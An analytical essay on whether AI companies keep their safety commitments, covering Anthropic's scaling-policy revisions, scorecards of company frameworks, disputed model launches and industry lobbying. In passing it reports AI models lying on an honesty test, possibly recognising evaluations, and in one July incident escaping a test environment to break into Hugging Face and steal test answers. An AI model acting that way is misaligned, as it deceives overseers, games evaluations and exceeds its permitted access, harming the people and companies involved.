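Meta's threshold for catastrophic risk gave the company a way out of its commitment. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, the threshold depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a rival's model already offered the same help, Meta's model arguably enabled nothing uniquely and so stayed below the threshold. Meta would then have no exception to announce, because by its own definition the commitment would not have applied.

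OpenAI's 2025 clause was the most demanding of these because it required a public announcement and set a floor. Even so, one careless release could have loosened several companies' obligations at once. OpenAI could have lowered its standard to just above the careless company's, and Meta's threshold would have risen.

### The incentive not to find danger

A company with a pause pledge has a reason to decide that its model isn't dangerous. Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, says that as the company prepared for the levels above ASL-3, its staff knew it could suffer great damage if it declared a model over the threshold. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities, or that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He had a reason to stress the pledge's bad effects, since he was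 arguing for dropping it, but this is still an awkward thing for an employee to admit.

A small inequality shows what creates the pressure. Let *C* be the cost of the pause, *p* the chance that someone exposes a false denial, and *L* what the company would lose if that happened. A company that cares only about money reports that it has crossed a threshold only if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

If a pause would cost $2 billion and exposure would cost $5 billion, the company reports the crossing only if it sees more than a 40 percent chance of exposure. Managers who would be ashamed to deny the result and employees who might talk give it more reason to report. But a pause costs more as the company's revenue and number of close rivals grow, so a pledge that was strong enough for a small lab may be too weak for a large one.

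In practice *p* may be close to zero, because of what Karnofsky calls the "grey zone", the gap between no longer being able to show that a model is safe and being able to show convincingly that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, so no outsider could have proved it wrong if it had denied crossing the threshold.

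A lab can also avoid finding danger by testing badly, even unintentionally. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step before answering. It judged the risk of serious underestimation to be low. But a manager who fears what a harder test would find has little reason to ask for one.

Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic was close to one of these thresholds. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic's policy required a written case about the dangers of misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue aims their makers did not intend. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do that work, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the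 model, as it had promised, and version 3.0 then abolished the threshold.

Anthropic could have corrected the inequality by raising *p*, for instance by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a line. Version 3.0 mostly lowers *C* instead. Admitting that a model is dangerous no longer leads to a general pause, so Anthropic has less to lose by admitting it, and Karnofsky expects more honest Risk Reports as a result. I think he is right about the incentive, but the public gets a more truthful warning in exchange for losing the action that the warning used to require.

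### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky does credit the early policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak, or trick into giving answers that the company has tried to block. Anthropic's researchers prioritized filters called Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy required robust protection against chemical and biological misuse. Many other teams then had to cooperate. Engineers had to build the filters into the product and keep them cheap to run, and other staff had to deal with customers whose innocent questions the filters blocked. People did this work despite having other priorities because the goal was published and had the leadership's support.

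Karnofsky argues that the jailbreak goal worked because it was ambitious but achievable. The goals for the higher levels appeared to include protecting model weights from the best-funded state hackers. He sees no plausible way to do that within a couple of years except by pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down about as much. Faced with an impossible target, people either gambled on long shots or made small improvements and hoped the deadline wouldn't arrive soon. The Roadmap is his attempt to set goals that staff will work towards, and the same preference shapes his view of what outsiders should ask companies for.

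Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disputes even this success. Replying to Karnofsky's post, he estimated that someone could jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours of effort, which would be a trivial obstacle for anyone serious about building a weapon, though he said he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified all the effort. The case is therefore better evidence that a promise can redirect a company's work than that this promise made the world much safer.

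### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Karnofsky denies that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. He believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another lab's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. But Birch does the same in the first table, where it earns 9 if Alder is careful. To show that the labs aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, Karnofsky needs the stronger claim that these companies wouldn't want a mutual slowdown either.

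Suppose that if two companies, Alder and Birch, were both careful, Birch would be stuck in second place with a profit of 2, while a race would bring it 3. Birch would then prefer to race, even if Alder promised to be careful too. Someone would have to pay Birch to be careful or compel it.

Anthropic's policy document, however, describes the situation as a collective action problem, which companies can sometimes solve by agreement. This difference affects what anyone should ask of the labs. In September 2026, the leaders of four labs endorsed a slower pace. That is some evidence against Karnofsky's view, though the endorsement required no sacrifice from them and doesn't show whether a joint promise would hold.

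### Broken trust

Habryka's main complaint is about trust. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him up so he couldn't act on a later temptation. He accepts that the text always allowed revisions, but says Anthropic's defenders often dismissed or insulted people who predicted the company would use that power. He therefore regards version 3.0 as breaking a meaningful promise.

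Habryka says he had also told Anthropic staff that they could not secure their models against state-backed hackers and would change the requirement before they had to meet it. He says they answered that he lacked the expertise to judge. Karnofsky largely concedes the point in his post, writing that he had himself doubted such security was achievable if powerful AI came soon, but thought it worth agreeing on the goal and working out the rest later. Outsiders who read the requirement as a plan had no way to know that he saw it this way.

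Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he rejects the idea that loosening a policy is inherently dishonourable, and wants people to judge each change on its merits. That is reasonable for a document that describes a company's current practice, but less so for one that helped the company recruit staff and win goodwill, because recruits and supporters were responding to what they thought Anthropic would do later. Some critics said people had made career decisions because of the pledge, although Karnofsky said he had seen few specific examples.

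Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the pledge and paused, but Anthropic believed it would then lose its place at the frontier. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge openly and offer something in exchange. They prefer the last option because they never thought a pause was likely, and they think it is better to admit a constraint than to keep a commitment nobody will follow.

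Williams and Freund still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and they doubt that a worrying Risk Report would attract as much attention. Karnofsky thinks that a lone pause in the current political climate would make Anthropic look deluded and encourage its competitors. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic could have made cheap promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff working on the Roadmap's goals. This objection is strong because the collective action problem can't explain why those promises are missing.

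### Since version 3.0

Anthropic made some parts of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* stricter in later revisions. In April it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. By version 3.4, the policy also stated that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in situations its promises don't cover, though this commits it only to considering a pause.

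The threshold for AI that automates AI research has moved twice. It triggers the compulsory outside review and determines which models the two promises of delay cover. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains that this means doubling the progress of AI itself, which is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. If AI normally improves ninefold in a year by the company's measure, it would have to improve 81-fold in a year to meet the threshold.

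In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It reasoned that a steady trend will probably continue, while the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But a lab whose AI did most of its research could stay below the threshold if, for example, a chip shortage held back the rest of the work.

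The new documents have some substance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes more than sixty pages to the danger of misaligned models and lists weaknesses in its own argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company finished building an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months before the Roadmap's target date, though Anthropic both set that goal and judged that it had met it.

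On 30 November 2026, Anthropic held back a model even though no pledge required it to. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) instead describes a pause in general release, which would still let the company use the model internally.

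Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened. Investors may have been reacting to something else, such as that weekend's rumours that the company had found a way to defeat encryption. But if they did welcome the delay, a short pause costs a leading lab less than assumed in the first table, and Anthropic gave up its pledge partly to avoid a cost it had overestimated. A six-week delay is a much easier test than the open-ended pause Anthropic once promised. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory, but Anthropic itself will judge that progress.

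## How well have the companies kept their promises?

Sixteen companies made the same eight promises to the White House, so researchers can compare their records. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find flaws. The researchers looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

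The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did best on marking AI-generated images and sound, with an average score of 92 percent. Half of the companies made no models that produce images or sound and received full marks by default, which raised the average. The other half averaged 84 percent, still higher than the score for any other commitment. All sixteen companies also described what their models could do, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway.

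The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme for catching insiders who might steal the weights. The paper gives the average score as 17 percent in its abstract and 23 percent in its results, and the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure. Some of the zeros went to companies that largely don't develop models and so have few weights to protect. Half the companies also scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. This is odd, since such a reward only attracts reports if people know about it.

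The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the extra two months probably don't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the promises better. If so, we can't learn much from the gap about whether signing changed what anyone did. The study doesn't compare the companies' conduct before and after they signed.

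### Why a score partly measures publicity

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had promised to publish evidence for only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. A lab that has excellent security but doesn't disclose it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves, gets the same zero as a lab with no security.

Suppose two labs each do 24 of the 30 things on the list, but one publishes evidence of 22 and the other of only 10. They would score 73 and 33 percent, although they behave equally well. The error can also favour a company. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

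Companies disclose less about the products they build on their models than about the models themselves. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of 30 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as shopping or writing code for a user. By the end of 2025, developers had published a system card for the agent itself in only four cases, and had released no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents. Many had documented only the underlying model, which may behave differently once it can browse the web and spend money. Few of these omissions break a promise, because most of the promises concern models.

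### How much the frameworks promise

A company can easily keep a promise that requires very little, so *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the promises themselves. It scored the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Frameworks scored higher for detail and firm commitments, so "we will" earned more than "we may".

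Anthropic scored 34 percent and OpenAI 33, while Cohere scored lowest, at 8. The median was 18. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach. But a company that copied the best provision in the twelve frameworks on each of the 65 points would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could promise a good deal more without devising new provisions. That figure may slightly overstate what they could promise, because companies outside the five leading American labs had the best provision on 16 of the points, and a company with weaker models can promise ambitious safeguards that it doesn't expect to need soon.

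The researchers read only the companies' frameworks, so the study can't show whether anyone kept a promise. They work for or with SaferAI, a research group that helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework. G42 came third in the study. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and kept those scores when they revised the study in 2026, so the results don't reflect Anthropic's decision to drop its general pause pledge.

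The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ on preparing for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

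Anyone can check the finding about pause pledges by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies. The grades depend much more on who gives them. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One indicator used in the grading is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy, even if it has kept all its promises.

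Four of the nine companies, including all three that failed, didn't answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less evidence about them. Mistral replied that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights and leave customers to add the safety controls they need.

The three scorecards use different methods, yet Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in each. This makes it less likely that one group's bias explains the ranking. But all three depend heavily on what companies publish, so they could all be overrating the companies that publish more.

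### Three disputed launches

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, looks for launches where a company seems to have broken a particular rule. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sorts the group's cases by whether the company evaded a rule, ignored it or changed it, and she accuses OpenAI and Google of evasion.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against the model itself misbehaving inside the company, for example by sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them.

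OpenAI had already given its defence in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It wrote that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It believed that this model could not, but admitted that it had no robust test of that ability and was relying on substitutes. It also admitted that its monitoring of the model's internal use would have been inadequate if the rule had applied.

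OpenAI treated the model as capable of dangerous hacking because it couldn't rule that out, but it didn't apply the same reasoning to the model's ability to work alone. It had the safeguards for hacking ready, but was still building the ones it would have needed if it had been as cautious about the model working alone.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's statement that the model had gone through the company's full testing process and that its internal Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the judgement about independence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found them unambiguous. Encode's president was one of the Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers, so the companies' critics are not entirely independent of each other. Even if OpenAI had always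 intended the narrower rule, it could have corrected the wording before the launch that depended on it.

The case against Google is weaker. On 12 February 2026, the company updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google had promised a new evaluation whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published one, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations still applied. Asked again, Google said that it had also run further safety tests on the update and that these showed the launch was safe.

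Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro seven days later and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this model. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, describes the Deep Think upgrade as the technical foundation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fits her inference but doesn't prove it. If she is right, Google's first answer was misleading. But Google may still have kept its promise, because it had promised to evaluate the model, and Stelling and colleagues found no commitment in its framework to publish the results. Google updated the framework in April. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on the Frontier Risk blog, the update makes it easier to understand when the company reassesses a new version of a model.

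xAI ignored a rule that was much clearer. In its framework of 20 August 2025, the company set a condition for deploying a model, which was that it must lie less than half the time on a test called MASK. In one item, a tourist asks the model, which is playing a zoo's marketing assistant, whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model counts as lying if its answer contradicts what it says when someone asks it plainly.

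Six days later, xAI published its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. xAI wrote that this wasn't a serious concern because the model was for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant. The framework contained no exception for coding models. Its introduction refers to thresholds that xAI (2025) "may utilize", so the company could have argued that it had made no firm promise, but it didn't.

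xAI clearly broke its rule, though the rule probably did little for safety. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, argues that MASK measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, which has little to do with whether it would secretly pursue its own goals. A model might also behave well because it recognises the test. Gallagher notes that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just under the limit. xAI may have started to take the rule seriously, or trained the model until it narrowly passed.

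### Changing the rule first

Gallagher's example of changing a rule is Anthropic's decision to drop its general pause pledge. Stelling and colleagues found less conspicuous changes. In a February 2025 draft, xAI said it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in some situations, but by August it said only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of acceleration that would cross one of its thresholds. From September 2025, its framework referred only to "historical rates".

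Neither company explained these changes, whereas Anthropic published its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may simplify its documents while improving what it does in practice. But once a company removes the number, outsiders can no longer tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. A company that edits its promises before they become inconvenient will therefore look better in a count of broken promises.

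### Promises kept at a cost

OpenAI provides the best example of a company keeping an expensive promise. Its framework said that if a model reached "Critical", the highest level of danger, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI confirmed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn a high score. OpenAI's largest planned run and much other work involving Astra were still on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring needed about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watched. Fortune (2026)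 reported that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety.

OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra under stricter security, so it did not literally "halt further development". Critics also thought it should have acted sooner. In July, two other OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026), several experts said these models seemed to meet the definition of "Critical". OpenAI didn't say whether they did. It suspended some uses of its models in research immediately after the break-in, but didn't announce the pause in training until August.

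It is hard to know how much the written promise mattered, because Anthropic did something similar without one. By then its policy no longer required a general pause. In mid-August it was still arguing that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions during tests. Both labs had just had alarming incidents, and more than 1,100 employees of leading labs had signed a letter asking for a way to slow development if necessary. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it hadn't paused.

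OpenAI's promise may still have helped, because staff could point to its threshold and outsiders could ask about it in July. But Anthropic paused too, so OpenAI might have paused even without its promise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed both pauses but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, which "ad hoc decisions" by each company can't provide. By August, OpenAI was rewriting its framework, so the promise it had partly kept may be changed or dropped.

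Anthropic kept a different kind of promise when it refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company lost the contract because it was worried about autonomous weapons and surveillance of people in the United States. This is strong evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue to keep some of its limits. But it had earlier banned military uses more broadly, so it was defending what remained of a policy it had already relaxed. It is also much harder for a company to check what a customer does under a contract than to refuse to sign one. When journalists asked Amodei about a military strike that had reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used the model.

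### Which promises companies keep

Companies seem most likely to keep promises that are cheap, specific and easy for outsiders to check, but there are exceptions in both directions.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Can outsiders check? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe what models can do (White House) | Low, and it helps sales | Yes | All 16 companies did |
| Protect model weights (White House) | High | Barely | 11 of 16 showed no evidence |
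| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Low | Yes | 12 of 20 had done so by December 2025 |
| Deploy only models that lie less than half the time on MASK (xAI) | A delayed launch or more training | Yes, if xAI publishes the score | Broken within about a week |
| Halt development at "Critical" (OpenAI) | High | Partly | Partly kept |
| Pause if safeguards are not ready (Anthropic) | Very high | Partly | Narrowed before it was tested |

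The Seoul promise should have been the easiest to keep, since a company only had to write a document by a known date. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that still haven't published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Five of the six are based outside the United States, so American journalists and researchers may put less pressure on them, and without that pressure companies may break even a promise that is easy to check. xAI published late. In its draft, xAI (2025) promised an updated version within three months, but took six.

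The advantage of visible promises is also smaller than the evidence suggests, because Wang and colleagues count a promise kept in secret as unkept. The individual cases are biased in a different way, because the Midas Project looks for failures and companies announce their own restraint. Neither has much reason to report an ordinary launch in which a lab followed its rules.

How much a company would lose by keeping a promise is the hardest factor to judge, because few promises that require a large sacrifice have come due. OpenAI's pause came after a public scandal, and Anthropic withdrew its general pledge before having to act on it, so neither shows what a lab would do if keeping its word meant losing a close race without public scrutiny. xAI's honesty limit is a clearer test, because the company set an exact number and then published the score that broke it. It released the model anyway,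 although holding it back would at most have delayed a coding product.

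## Do AI companies want the regulation they ask for?

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, the state's AI safety law, by making companies monitor new models during training and testing and by requiring stronger cybersecurity throughout development. It had lobbied against the same law a year earlier, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A lab that can't keep an expensive promise unless its rivals keep it too may honestly want a law that binds them all. But it may also want to burden those rivals, or to help pass a mild law before someone proposes a harsh one.

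### What the companies have supported

In 2024, the companies had to take a position on a serious safety bill for the first time. SB 1047, by California state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks.

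Anthropic said it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. It wanted the state to punish companies after a catastrophe instead of policing their precautions beforehand, and it objected to a new state agency. Wiener made many of the changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI built the kind of models the bill covered, said California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it covered only the most expensive models and he thought smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

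Wiener returned in 2025 with the narrower SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed before the legislature voted. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), asked Newsom to treat a lab as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. His best argument was that federal testers have national security expertise that a state lacks. But OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the European code, so under its own proposal California's law would have required almost nothing more of it.

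By June 2026 OpenAI (2026) supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It also favoured Congress stopping states from enforcing their own rules once a "comprehensive" federal framework covers the same risks. 404 Media reports that Anthropic had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. In February Anthropic (2026) backed a campaign group that rejects any federal override of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. A federal law could meet OpenAI's condition by being comprehensive and still be weaker than the state laws it replaced.

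| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Federal override | Federal proposals in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then cautiously favourable | Endorsed SB 53; Amodei cites both as templates | Only if federal safeguards are stronger | Wants government to be able to block dangerous models |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Lobbied against SB 53; now supports both | Yes, with a comprehensive federal law | Backs the FRONTIER Act |
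| Google | Opposed | – | Asked for it in 2025 | Its AI chief proposed an industry standards body |
| Meta | Opposed | – | – | Signed a voluntary White House accord |
| xAI | Musk favoured it | – | – | Musk wants rivals to test each other's models |

A dash doesn't mean that a company was neutral, because trade associations often lobby for companies that say little themselves.

Most of the federal positions date from the weeks around Amodei's September essay. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would put outside evaluators inside the labs. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a standards body like the one American stockbrokers run for themselves. At the same time, Anthropic doubted Senate talks that OpenAI supported. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu,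 2026) reports that Anthropic feared the talks would let the industry police itself.

### Where the money went

American law lets super PACs raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Several people and companies with a stake in AI gave large sums to such groups or their allies before the 2026 midterms.

| Donor | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | $50m | Leading the Future, a super PAC for lighter regulation |
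| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | $25m | Leading the Future |
| Meta | $65m, less $25m in refunds | Four super PACs that back AI-friendly candidates |
| Anthropic | $40m | Public First Action, a campaign group for stronger regulation |
| Dario Amodei | $1m | A super PAC for stronger regulation |
| Google's employee-funded PAC | $0.9m | Candidates' campaigns |

Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to elect Donald Trump, so his spending is weak evidence of what xAI wants from AI law.

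PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026), a tally of federal filings up to 11 November, puts direct election spending at $36.0 million for Leading the Future and its affiliates and $26.8 million for the Public First network. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future's side spent $8.2 million against him, while the side asking for stricter rules spent $15.0 million for him.

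Lobbying budgets are much smaller. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*).

Anthropic barred Public First Action from using Anthropic's money to influence elections. Anthropic did not mention this restriction in its February announcement, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the group as backing congressional candidates. In July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the restriction applied to both of its donations. Even with this restriction, a group that receives $40 million for public education can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

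It is less clear whether OpenAI has funded a super PAC. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) denies that the company has given to any, and describes Brockman's donation as personal. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) names OpenAI among the donors who together gave more than $180 million to political groups. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports a text message in which Nathan Leamer, who runs the sister organisation of the super PAC Leading the Future, called OpenAI one of his four funders. Leading the Future told Transformer that OpenAI had never funded it or its affiliates. Leamer may have counted Brockman's donation as OpenAI's because Brockman is the company's president. Lehane advised on setting up the super PAC, though OpenAI says he is no longer involved.

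OpenAI employees have put money behind the other side. People who listed the company as their employer gave about $220,000 to Bores, Wiener and a third candidate, according to Inc. (2026), and a group of employees pledged more than $200,000 to a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future. In June, Brockman told colleagues that Leading the Future had become a distraction for the company and that he had no plans to give it more money. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had been expecting another $25 million from him.

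Meta started taking refunds in July (Anastasakos, 2026, *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*). The two AI networks mostly avoided close races in the general election. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races by late October. Campaign finance experts told him that the networks had realised how unpopular AI was.

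### Wanting a rule that binds the rival

A company can sincerely want regulation out of self-interest. In the earlier example of two labs, Alder and Birch, a large enough fine for going fast makes being careful the better choice for both. Each lab then earns 6 instead of 3 and never pays the fine, so Alder could lobby for such a law purely to make money.

This is also the best reply to David Sacks, who dared the labs to slow down without waiting for the government. In the example, he is asking Alder to prove that it wants 6 by being careful alone and earning 1.

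Sacks's challenge works better for measures that don't depend on what rivals do. A lab can report its models' misbehaviour or admit outside evaluators without falling behind, so a lab that asks for a law requiring these things but doesn't do them deserves suspicion. OpenAI and Anthropic have also each accepted some delay without waiting for rivals to do the same, and Anthropic's six-week pause in training came after Sacks's challenge.

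OpenAI's August request fits this account well. The company had just paid for monitoring that slowed its research, and a competitor without such monitoring could move faster. But the labs were also racing in 2024, when OpenAI opposed SB 1047. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) attributes some of the company's recent changes of position to the jump in what AI can do. This is plausible because OpenAI's models had broken into another company in July. It also means that OpenAI asked for binding rules after an embarrassing failure, having opposed them when the danger seemed distant.

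### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies that each stand to gain millions will organise and lobby, but millions of customers who each lose a few dollars won't. Stigler thought barriers against new competitors and restrictions on substitutes were among the most valuable things a government could give an industry. Butter producers, for instance, would like the state to suppress margarine.

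Bruce Yandle, another economist, added in 1983 that such rules pass more easily when there is a moral argument for them. Baptists in the American South had religious reasons for wanting a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Bootleggers wanted the ban too, because they made money when their legal competitors were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it.

In AI, the same executive may sincerely support a regulation and also benefit from it. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who said that Amodei was surely sincere in his September proposals and that they "would be good for his business over the long-term". An executive's sincerity therefore doesn't rule out regulatory capture, and people judging whether a law is good should look at how it affects competitors.

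Compliance takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose a testing regime costs $20 million a year. A lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a startup with $40 million would spend 50%. OpenAI itself warned California Governor Gavin Newsom in 2025 that young firms often couldn't absorb such costs as easily as large ones. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has also objected on behalf of smaller firms.

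Perault's *AI Model Facts*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, argues that even disclosure rules favour large companies. A large platform may have thousands of lawyers to check a report for mistakes, while a startup may not have one. Perault would instead require a short fact sheet with a model's release date, the languages it supports, its scores on standard tests and a few similar items. Almost any company could produce that, but the public would not learn from it whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and Perault wants everything beyond the fact sheet to be voluntary.

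A revenue threshold answers much of this objection. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so a ten-person startup doesn't have to hire anyone to meet them. Amodei pointed to such thresholds in August, in reply to criticism Baker had made on a podcast. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has favoured either exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget or cover only the most advanced models.

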